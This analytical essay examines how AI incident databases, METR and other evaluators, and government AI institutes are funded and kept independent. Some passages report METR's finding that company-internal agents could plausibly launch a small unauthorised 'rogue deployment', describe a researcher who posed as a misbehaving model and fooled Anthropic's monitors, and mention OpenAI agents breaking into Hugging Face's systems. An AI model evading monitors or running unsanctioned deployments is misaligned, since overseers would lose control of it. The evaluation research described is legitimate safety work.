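A record in the AI Incident Database has a number, a title, a date, a short summary and links to the reports behind it. Incident 1544, for instance, concerns a Waymo robotaxi that reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio in April 2026 and ended up in a waterway. Some records also have labels for the type of harm or its technical cause, but labelling takes expert time. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 214 of more than 750 incidents had labels under the main scheme for harms, and 188 under the main one for causes.

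Paeth and colleagues, who include the database's editors, also describe cases that no definition settles. Dutch officials wrongly accused many families of fraud over childcare benefits, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record this as one incident or as one per family, and it is unclear when the harm began or ended. For tracking trends, consistency matters more than which option the editors choose.

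### Two editors and 1,618 incidents

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database with sponsorship from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups. The database has collected reports since 2018 and opened to the public in November 2020. In 2022 a separate nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, began hiring staff to run it. UL Research Institutes announced in 2024 that its Digital Safety Research Institute would also help (*DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents*), and the database lists four of the institute's engineers as collaborators. Open Philanthropy gave $100,000 for maintenance.

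The AI Incident Database has therefore survived a change of host, but its editing depends on very few people. It lists two incident editors, Daniel Atherton, who also teaches at Georgetown University, and McGregor, who runs the organisation and leads a group at MLCommons. Atherton has submitted 3,336 reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) counts 5,866 submissions in all, which would make his share 57%. (The two figures seem to date from about the same time, since both sources give 934 anonymous submissions.) If Atherton left, the records would remain, and anyone can download the data and reuse the open-source code. But the database would probably add new incidents much more slowly until someone replaced him.

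So far, the rate of new incidents has increased. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 101 new incidents for August to October 2025, and Atherton (2026) counts 108 for the next three months. From May to July 2026, the database added 148 and reached Incident 1618. The editors have published their roundups less often, going from monthly to every two months in 2024 and every three months in 2025.

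The 148 records partly reflect targeted searching and a backlog of older incidents, so they shouldn't be read as a rise in harm. At least 15 of them, about a tenth, concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. After seeing reports of fake videos around its election, Atherton worked backwards through the local news and found incidents that foreign media had mostly ignored. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Roughly two in five of the batch's first 122 records have dates before 2026, and one goes back to January 2020.

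Some of this delay comes from a long-standing backlog. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (2023) found that many news links submitted without a full report had been in the queue for one to two years. The database still credits researchers at Georgetown and the University of California, Irvine, with collecting many incidents that it has yet to add.

Heavy use has also raised the AIID's running costs. In November 2025 users downloaded the equivalent of nearly 80,000 copies of the database, and in December traffic exceeded the free capacity of its servers. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, writes that philanthropic money does not suit maintenance, and asks companies that sell AI governance and compliance services to sponsor the database. The first sponsors would join for a one-year trial led by one such company, Trustible.

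Like charging vaccine makers for flu surveillance, this makes sense because the companies need the data for their own products. But the vaccine makers have no seat on the group that advises on spending, whereas McGregor offers sponsors early access and "direct input into the development of the database". A compliance company may prefer records that make its services look necessary. This risk is modest as long as every record links to public reports that readers can check. A bigger weakness is that a one-year trial offers no more security than a one-year grant.

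### The OECD's automatic monitor

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that needs far less editing. The process, described in OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, starts with Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and supplies groups of articles about the same event. A small OpenAI model discards the events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could have. The models then repeat both steps on the individual articles, and the most common result becomes the event's label. Another model writes a summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and its severity.

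In spring 2026 the OECD listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AI Incident Database listed 1,460 incidents. By mid-September the OECD's total had reached about 17,000.

Duplication explains part of the difference. The OECD's system adds articles to an event for only four days, so a lawsuit filed a year after a death can count as a second incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched both sources for cases in 2024 and 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged or failed to discourage suicide or self-harm. The OECD monitor produced 85 matches, but only four individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The AI Incident Database produced 14 matches, including eight individual cases. The comparison isn't neutral, because the two searches used different filters and McGregor co-wrote the paper. Still, it suggests that the OECD's larger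 total greatly exaggerates its advantage in coverage.

Both sources missed nearly all of the harm. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published figures, the number of ChatGPT users and ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI chatbots to estimate how often chatbots responded badly in conversations about suicide or self-harm in the United States. They estimated about 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total number of these conversations rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from roughly 60% to 33%. These estimates assume that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. If they are even roughly right, the number of harmful conversations grew while the chance of any one conversation going badly fell, and neither database could have shown this from its count.

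News-based databases are best at recording sudden, dramatic harm to people who can get a journalist's attention, especially in English. They do badly with cases such as a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country whose press few editors read. Human editors can partly correct for this, as Atherton did in Kosovo, but each correction changes what the database covers. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a stable bias largely cancels out in comparisons between two periods. The OECD's fixed procedure is better for such comparisons. The OECD can also measure incidents as a share of all AI news, and that share has recently fallen.

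However, the OECD's procedure stays the same only until someone changes the software. The OECD replaced its older methods in November 2024 and has been reprocessing earlier records to match, which would be a huge job for two human editors. The OpenAI models it names date from 2024 and early 2025, so it will presumably have to update its methods and reprocess records again when OpenAI withdraws them.

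The OECD is a more secure owner than a small nonprofit because member governments pay for it, but its AI incidents monitor has also relied on support from a charity, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The monitor would be harder for outsiders to preserve if the OECD stopped running it, because its website limits downloads to 100 results at a time, while anyone can copy the whole AI Incident Database.

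### What companies must report

Mandatory reports could reveal incidents that never reach the news. The existing duties are narrow, though, and none of them feeds a public database.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act also requires reports to national authorities about "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, but this duty will probably have little effect for some time because the EU has postponed the rules for these systems. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the same amendment gives the AI Office sole supervision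 of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. That should bring more reports to one place, but Mengesha and colleagues found no EU body with a duty to combine the reports or share them with the public.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Their incident-reporting rules cover only a handful of leading developers and only extreme events, such as catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Neither law requires the state to publish individual reports, although California must issue anonymised annual summaries from 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois among the states that have enacted incident reporting for such developers.

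Even a striking event can fall outside these definitions. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. The state may go further, since *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in November. For now, regulators will learn about some incidents that the public never sees, and anyone who wants a public record across companies still has to rely on the news.

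### Epoch AI's project money and core money

Other monitors follow the growth of AI. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, tracks models, chips and data centres. It publishes the donations it receives of $70,000 or more. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety, gave Epoch $2.74 million for a public data centre tracker. In October Coefficient gave Epoch another $22.7 million in general support.

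The first grant pays for Epoch staff to find data centres and estimate their size, but only for that tracker. If the money ran out, the published figures would soon be out of date because companies keep building. General support can pay the same staff to continue this work, correct old estimates, or start tracking something new before a donor asks for it. Epoch has also received project grants for repairs, including $70,000 in March 2025 to improve its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, but someone had to notice the problem and apply.

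Epoch AI can choose how to spend its core funding, but it still depends on its main donor, Coefficient Giving. Coefficient provided about $48 million of the $50 million in donations for which Epoch states an amount, or roughly 96%. Epoch received Coefficient's larger general grants in June 2022, April 2023, April 2024, April 2025 and October 2026, so it has needed a new one every 10 to 18 months.

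Epoch also does paid work for governments and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. This makes it less dependent on donors but more dependent on the companies whose progress it measures. It therefore seeks full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It also tries to charge at least what consultants charge, so that donations don't subsidise its clients, and puts any profit into public research. It invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares because it expects them to gain value in the situations where its work matters most.

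### The Longterm Wiki

The Longterm Wiki shows how quickly maintenance of a resource can stop when it depends on one person. The wiki is an online reference about organisations and debates in AI safety and related fields. Its creator, Ozzie Gooen, used AI models to write the pages, at about $3 to $6 per basic page. Foresight Institute's *Ozzie Gooen*, a 2026 profile by one of his funders, calls the wiki his main current project. Yet a notice on the wiki says active maintenance ended in May 2026.

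The notice gives no reason, but Gooen's later plans suggest one. He ran the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) and did most of the work himself in its last year. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, he explains that limited computing budgets had held him back, that he expected powerful AI to arrive soon, and that he was leaving for a safety job at Google DeepMind. QURI has no full-time staff left. It has enough money to maintain its main software for at least four years, so a lack of money for servers doesn't explain the wiki's neglect. Gooen lists three tools that QURI will keep running and two it will close, and the wiki is in neither group.

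Nobody is updating the pages that readers still use. A page about a funder that Gooen last revised in May would miss every grant since, including Epoch's $22.7 million. Some of the percentages and grades were guesses generated by the AI model, and readers can no longer expect anyone to correct them. Another group could probably regenerate the text cheaply with a newer model, but it would still need someone who knows the field to check the result and keep checking it.

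## METR and the donor funding of independent evaluators

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It can test models that companies keep private only because the companies give it access. Another group could rebuild most of the Longterm Wiki from public sources, but it couldn't test these models without the same access. METR relies on donors for money, and some of the wealth behind their donations belongs to early investors in Anthropic, one of the companies METR assesses.

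### METR's work in 2026

METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. Its *Why donate?* says that this length doubled about every seven months for six years. In 2026, METR put more of its effort into assessing AI companies themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

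The report assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

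One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes. Monitors can read much of a current model's reasoning, so METR concluded that models would find it very hard to use the same tricks.

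METR has said that its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude should not be called audits, because it did them under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. It now publishes its assessments, though companies can remove some details.

If METR closed, no other body would be obliged to take over its work. Others could keep using Hawk, METR's software for running evaluations at large scale, because METR has released the code. At least one government unit already uses it. The staff's judgement and their working relationships with four or five companies would be much harder to pass on.

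### What METR accepts and refuses

METR lists a wide range of donors. Its first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding scheme housed at TED. It has since received money from Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

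METR takes no money from AI companies, but it accepts large amounts of free access to their models, which it needs for evaluations and also uses for its own research and engineering. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (September 2026) objects that model usage is the main product these companies sell, so accepting millions of dollars' worth of it is not so different from accepting cash. The objection is weak for evaluations, since an evaluator has to run the model somehow and a company that charged for this could price out its critics. It is stronger for engineering, because METR would have to pay for that usage if a company stopped providing it for free.

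METR has become stricter about gifts from AI company employees. In an earlier fundraising appeal, it said it was open to them as long as they made up less than half its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. It now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a leading AI company. The rule does not mention former employees, who may still own shares.

Refusing this money can make it harder to hire. METR said in the same appeal that it competes with AI companies for staff and that fundraising limited its recruiting to some degree. But it hired heavily in 2026 with donors' support, so the stricter rule doesn't seem to have limited its hiring much.

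### The team inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company on a continuing basis. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company laptops and desks, and they can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff do.

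The main argument for this arrangement is that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The problem arose well before the final version of the model, so testing that version could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing is sound.

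METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require it to remove information in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design, and decides what falls into them. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*).

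These removals can matter a lot. In November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. A committee of British MPs asked for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused in a letter of 4 December because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Donors therefore have to trust part of the work they fund without being able to check it.

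Anthropic can also end the arrangement. Gyges points out that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government examiners. Ending the arrangement would do Anthropic some harm, because it made the promise publicly and signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But the accord would presumably let it choose a different evaluator. Anthropic already works with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, so it could drop METR and still say that it had outside evaluators. More donations would not prevent that.

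### Where the donors' wealth comes from

*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor to AI safety work and to Epoch AI. It also reports that Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research with a $36 million grant, and that Redwood is one of the two groups OpenAI asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

METR does not name Coefficient among its donors, but Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof.

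Coefficient's main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook. Anthropic's May 2021 announcement of its first investment round listed Moskovitz as an investor, along with Eric Schmidt, who funds Schmidt Sciences, and Jaan Tallinn, who led the round and is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Three of the largest funders of AI safety therefore draw on money from early Anthropic investors. It is less clear how much of the company these investors still own, and some have reportedly moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. They no longer profit personally from those stakes, but the charities still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

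Company wealth also reaches evaluators through donations from employees. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and builds tools for examining them, reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of these donations were unrestricted, and neither company gave anything itself. The figures count only people who were employees when they gave, so any donations from former employees would be in addition to the 38%.

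If Anthropic's share price halved and its employees cut their gifts in proportion, a nonprofit with Transluce's 2025 income would lose 16% of its revenue. Without reserves, that would mean cutting about one job in six. The loss could be larger, because people tend to feel less generous when their savings shrink, or smaller, if donors had already sold their shares and set the money aside.

Donations could soon grow much larger. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan stresses that this is a projection, and it covers giving to all causes, most of it unrelated to AI safety. But 1% of it would be $400 million, about as much as Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. Anthropic has since gone public, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows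 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The listing makes it easier for its employees and early investors to turn shares into donations.

When AI companies grow, evaluators have more to test, and funding that follows share prices grows too. Epoch AI holds some AI shares for this reason. But if an accident brought share prices down, evaluators would lose income just when governments and the public most wanted their help. A nonprofit about to publish a damaging report would also know that the report could make its own donors poorer, which is an odd position for an independent evaluator, though any one report is unlikely to move the price enough to matter.

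### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

AI safety groups have already lived through the failure of a donor whose wealth was tied to one company. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for work on AI risk, pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future. The fund planned to give at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. By late June it had reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and by September it had committed more than $160 million.

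In early November customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which did not have enough to repay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned together on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Grantees who had hired people or left jobs because of a promised grant got no notice, less than the three months that a district team in eastern Uganda said it got from PEPFAR.

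Even groups that had already received FTX money could lose it, because a bankruptcy estate can try to recover earlier payments for creditors. Effective Ventures, which housed several effective altruism charities, agreed to return about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, said it would return $1.25 million because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

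Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, invited applications from people who had lost grants, but it also paused most of its new commitments in the same fields while it worked out what to do. Its donors had lost wealth too, since Meta's shares fell by nearly two-thirds in 2022. The biggest remaining funder had less to give just as more people needed money. A small group called Nonlinear offered emergency sums of under $10,000. Some projects found new support and others presumably ended, but nobody seems to have counted them.

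FTX is an extreme case because its founder had committed fraud. A fall in AI share prices would leave donors poorer without wiping them out, and nobody would ask evaluators to return old gifts. But it might affect Coefficient, Schmidt, Tallinn and hundreds of company employees at once, so even a nonprofit with many donors could lose much of its income. The 2022 crash in one donor's business left AI companies largely unharmed. Court filings show that FTX's estate sold its stake in Anthropic in 2024 for far more than FTX had paid, with Jane Street among the buyers.

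### The argument over independence

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) says he thinks these ties are close enough to discredit the evaluators. The paper examines the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations that METR helped to launch. The Forum had published a letter saying that AI companies should use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman argues that many of its members don't qualify, because they share donors who invest in AI companies and because staff move freely between the companies, the charities and the evaluators.

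He applies the test in METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who read the full list of conflicts would trust an assessment materially less. He then imagines oil companies whose investors fund a charity that funds the inspectors. Most people would trust those inspectors less, even if they were all honest.

The Forum addresses such worries with a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. The company whose system is being tested must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. The evaluator must publish a policy on conflicts of interest and disclose the conflicts relevant to each evaluation, such as shares held by staff. Evaluators also complete a checklist, stating for instance whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

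*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) shows that several of these rules are narrower than they look. The employment question covers only people who hold both jobs at once. Someone who left the company last month, or who is negotiating to join it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 also doesn't require donors to reveal their stakes in AI companies, and no rule can stop an evaluator from worrying that it will lose future access if its report is harsh.

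One person who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks about a job at Anthropic. Goodfire, which OpenAI has chosen as an embedded assessor, had Anthropic as an investor in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't automatically bar Goodfire from the work.

Disclosure can also work better than the checklist, since Bak-Coleman found the job talks in METR's own published disclosures. Transluce goes further than AEF-1 in some respects. It bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems, and it discloses whether the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees have funded it. Outsiders could learn about the 38% only because Transluce also publishes the share of its revenue that comes from these sources.

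Another defence is that there are few other people to hire. Someone who has never trained a large model may miss the ways a company can fool itself or its auditors, and most people with that experience got it at an AI company. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, notes that AI companies often lure away the few people who could audit them. A rule against hiring former employees would therefore exclude many of the best candidates. This is a good reason to allow recent employment, but it doesn't justify leaving it off the form, much less letting people evaluate a company while they discuss a job there.

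Evaluators can also cite their published work as evidence of their independence. In May 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator that mainly wanted to keep its access would probably have been gentler. Still, readers cannot tell what an evaluator less close to Anthropic would have written, particularly when Anthropic has removed part of the evidence.

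In medicine, a Cochrane review found that studies paid for by drug and device makers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. Those makers usually funded the studies directly, whereas METR's donors neither commission its reports nor own outright the AI companies it evaluates. Their influence is probably weaker, but nobody has measured it. Bak-Coleman's critique is more convincing about public trust than about actual bias. Trust matters because evaluators, who can't fine a company or stop a release, have little else to offer.

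### Other ways to pay

An evaluator could charge the companies it tests, as financial auditors do. Fees recur as long as there are models to test, so they solve part of the problem of short grants. But a company that chooses and pays its evaluator can pick a lenient one. Financial auditors face legal penalties if they help a client deceive investors, while AI evaluators mostly face no equivalent. Transluce's rules let it accept fees if both sides disclose them, though by November 2026 it had never done a paid evaluation.

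The fee could come from a party that wants accurate results. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded AVERI in January 2026 to promote, but not conduct, outside audits of AI companies. He told Kahn that insurers, investors and large customers might all demand audits before doing business with a developer. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has good reason to want a strict audit, but less reason to care about harms too large or too diffuse for any insurance policy to cover, which are METR's main concern.

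AVERI itself relies on donations, including some from AI company employees. It had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. That budget comes to about $460,000 per person per year including overheads, a rough guide to the cost of expert staff in this field.

Grants from several funders at once offer an organization some protection, and are better than relying on one grant after another. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments that FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, obtained in 2025. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, and expected the mix of funders to help it offer long-term jobs and survive changes in funding.

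But the five funders are less varied than they appear. Three of them, Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, trace back to early Anthropic investors. Another, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, has received large grants from Coefficient. FAR.AI doesn't say how much each funder promised or for how long. If one of them provided $25 million of the $30 million, losing that funder would do far more damage than losing any of the others.

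The fifth funder is the AI Safety Fund, a pool that AI developers and philanthropies set up through the Frontier Model Forum. Pooling puts some distance between a company and the groups its money supports, because no single company pays for its own evaluator. But contributions are voluntary, and the Forum is the developers' own industry body. The fund is also small: its initial $10 million or so is about a third of what FAR.AI raised in a year. METR refuses company money, so it presumably would not take a grant from the fund.

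A compulsory levy would remove the companies' choice over whether to pay. Supporters of embedded evaluators often cite resident examiners in banks and resident inspectors at nuclear plants as precedents, and American regulators fund both largely through charges on the industry. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency covers its costs with assessments on the banks it supervises, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget in fees from the companies it licenses. Anthropic has copied the practice of having evaluators work on site, but without the industry charges or legal powers that these regulators have.

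Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, and EconoTimes reports that the proposal will cover their funding, access and independence. It could recommend anything from a levy to ordinary public grants. A company that drafts the rules for its own inspection deserves some suspicion, but Anthropic would at least find it harder to withdraw funding that came through government.

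The cost need not be high. If five companies each had 20 embedded evaluators at AVERI's cost per person, the total would be about $46 million a year. This would partly answer another of Gyges's complaints, that METR, with only about 35 employees, cannot keep track of a company with thousands. A levy of 0.05% on combined annual revenue of $100 billion would raise $50 million. Legislators would have to build in regular increases, or the sum could stay fixed while the work grew, as happened with the vaccine makers' contribution to flu surveillance. If the levy rose and fell with revenue, they would also need a reserve for years when revenue fell.

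Governments would then have to decide which evaluators get the money, and this would give officials a new way to punish unwelcome findings. An independent board with fixed terms could limit that risk. METR might be able to accept such money without changing its principles, because it already takes some funding from government bodies and the companies would have no say in who received the money.

### Whether lasting matters if powerful AI is near

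Some people think this concern with durability is misplaced because, if AI is about to transform the world, the next two or three years matter far more than the ten after that. They think donors should spend everything now on the best people available, and they would consider an organisation successful even if it ran out of money and closed in 2030.

The argument has become more persuasive. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes that a growing number of researchers and industry leaders consider the risk of losing control of AI urgent enough to slow development soon. She also calls the science of this risk nascent and says it is hard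 to put a confident limit on the danger even a few months ahead. On that view, money for research today could be worth several times as much as it would be in 2030.

The possibility that evaluation will matter most for only a limited period is a strong argument against endowments. An evaluator that wants to live off investment income of 4% a year needs to set aside $25 for every dollar it spends annually, and most of that money would remain unspent during the years that matter most. The argument is much weaker against commitments of two or three years. If there is a 20% chance each year that the period in which evaluation matters ends, for good or bad reasons, the chance that it is still going when a two-year grant runs out is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Even if the yearly chance is 50%, the figure is 25%, which is too high to ignore.

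Interruptions also do more damage when time is short. A six-month funding gap takes up 5% of a ten-year period but 25% of a two-year one, and AI companies can quickly hire any staff who leave. The Future Fund illustrates the risk. It was built to spend fast, and its grantees had no protection when the money stopped. Someone who expects powerful AI by 2028 should want evaluators to already have the money for their 2027 salaries.

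Donors also cannot buy good evaluation on short notice. METR spent years developing its tests and persuading developers to share confidential information before it could assess four companies at once in early 2026. A new group with the same budget would lack both the methods and the developers' trust. Donors who kept METR going when its work seemed less urgent made the later assessments possible.

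Automation could weaken this reply. If AI systems could design and judge evaluations, a new team with enough computing power might catch up within weeks. METR tested something similar by asking models to invent new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These abilities could improve quickly, so donors shouldn't assume they will need the same number of human evaluators in 2028. For now, though, models lack the skills that take people longest to develop.

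AI development may also take longer than the argument assumes, because companies or governments could agree to slow it. Such an agreement would create years of work for evaluators, who would have to check compliance for as long as it lasted. A field that had spent all its money by 2028 would have nobody to do this work.

A donor who takes short AI timelines seriously could pay for three years in advance, decide on renewal at least a year before the money runs out, and let the evaluator keep six months of costs in cash. The donor wouldn't need much confidence about the 2030s to do this. Most of the money would still fund work in the next few years, and AVERI's reserve, for example, would be about $3.3 million.

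## Government AI evaluation institutes in Britain, the United States and the EU

METR depends on donors for money and on AI companies for access to their models. A government could in principle solve both problems by funding the work from taxes and requiring companies by law to open their models to testers, so people often advise handing a fragile project to the state, as the Gates Foundation did with Avahan in India. Britain, the United States and the European Union have all set up bodies to test advanced AI. Britain's has plenty of money but no legal powers, the American one has had little of either, and the EU's has strong legal powers but few people to use them.

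### Britain's institute without a law

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. That November, ministers turned it into the AI Safety Institute. Its founding document was a policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Parliament has never passed an act establishing the institute in law. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it as a DSIT directorate, so ministers could close it or change its work without a parliamentary vote.

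The AI Security Institute hired quickly. It had 23 new researchers by February 2024 and a technical team of more than 30 by that May, according to the index of its blog (2026). In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, put the number of technical experts at over a hundred in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). The institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) by Adam Beaumont, its director at the time.

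In February 2025 ministers renamed the UK AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, told MPs that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) criticised the accompanying partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory, on the grounds that AI models have security flaws that make them risky in defence work. The research seems to have changed less than the new name suggests, as in 2026 the institute was still publishing studies of whether chatbots flatter their users and whether they admit to being AI.

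Funding for Britain's AI Security Institute is planned much further ahead than a typical grant. DSIT gave it £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year and planned £60 million for each of the next four years, ending in March 2030 (DSIT, 2025). The department said this would maintain current operations. But the annual sum doesn't rise with inflation, so if inflation were 2.5%, the last £60 million would buy about 7% less than the first £60 million. DSIT also calls its figures a guide and says it may move money away from work that isn't delivering the expected results.

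### Whether political support has weakened

In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, thought ministers were losing interest in Britain's institute and could dismantle it quickly. It gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, to defend the country's position on AI safety through opinion polls, press coverage and joint messaging with other groups. Civil servants can't campaign for their own budgets, so a public campaign for the institute needs money from outside government.

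Some evidence supported the worry. The institute's planned budget was lower than the year before, although DSIT's overall research budget was growing faster than inflation. Ministers also hadn't made the institute a statutory body, which the campaign group ControlAI says was promised.

Later evidence points the other way. On 24 October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, equal to half its four-year allocation. If the money covers the three years from April 2027, it will raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, also created a Cabinet committee on AI and gave the institute a part in drafting international standards for Britain's G20 presidency, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He called the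 institute "a global asset" and credited a Conservative predecessor, Rishi Sunak, with founding it, according to the Labour MP Liam Byrne's transcript, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Support from both main parties matters because either could win the next election.

So the institute looks safer than Founders Pledge feared. It is impossible to say how much the think tank's campaign contributed, and the AI security incidents of summer 2026 are a more obvious explanation. The grant was still probably a good bet. The extra £120 million is worth about $160 million, so the campaign only had to raise the chance of that funding by a tenth of a percentage point for its expected return to exceed its cost. But ministers' enthusiasm for the institute rose this much within a year, so it could presumably fall as fast.

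More money has not given the institute any power over companies. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to a model before release. It lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any legal power to demand access to a model or to halt its use.

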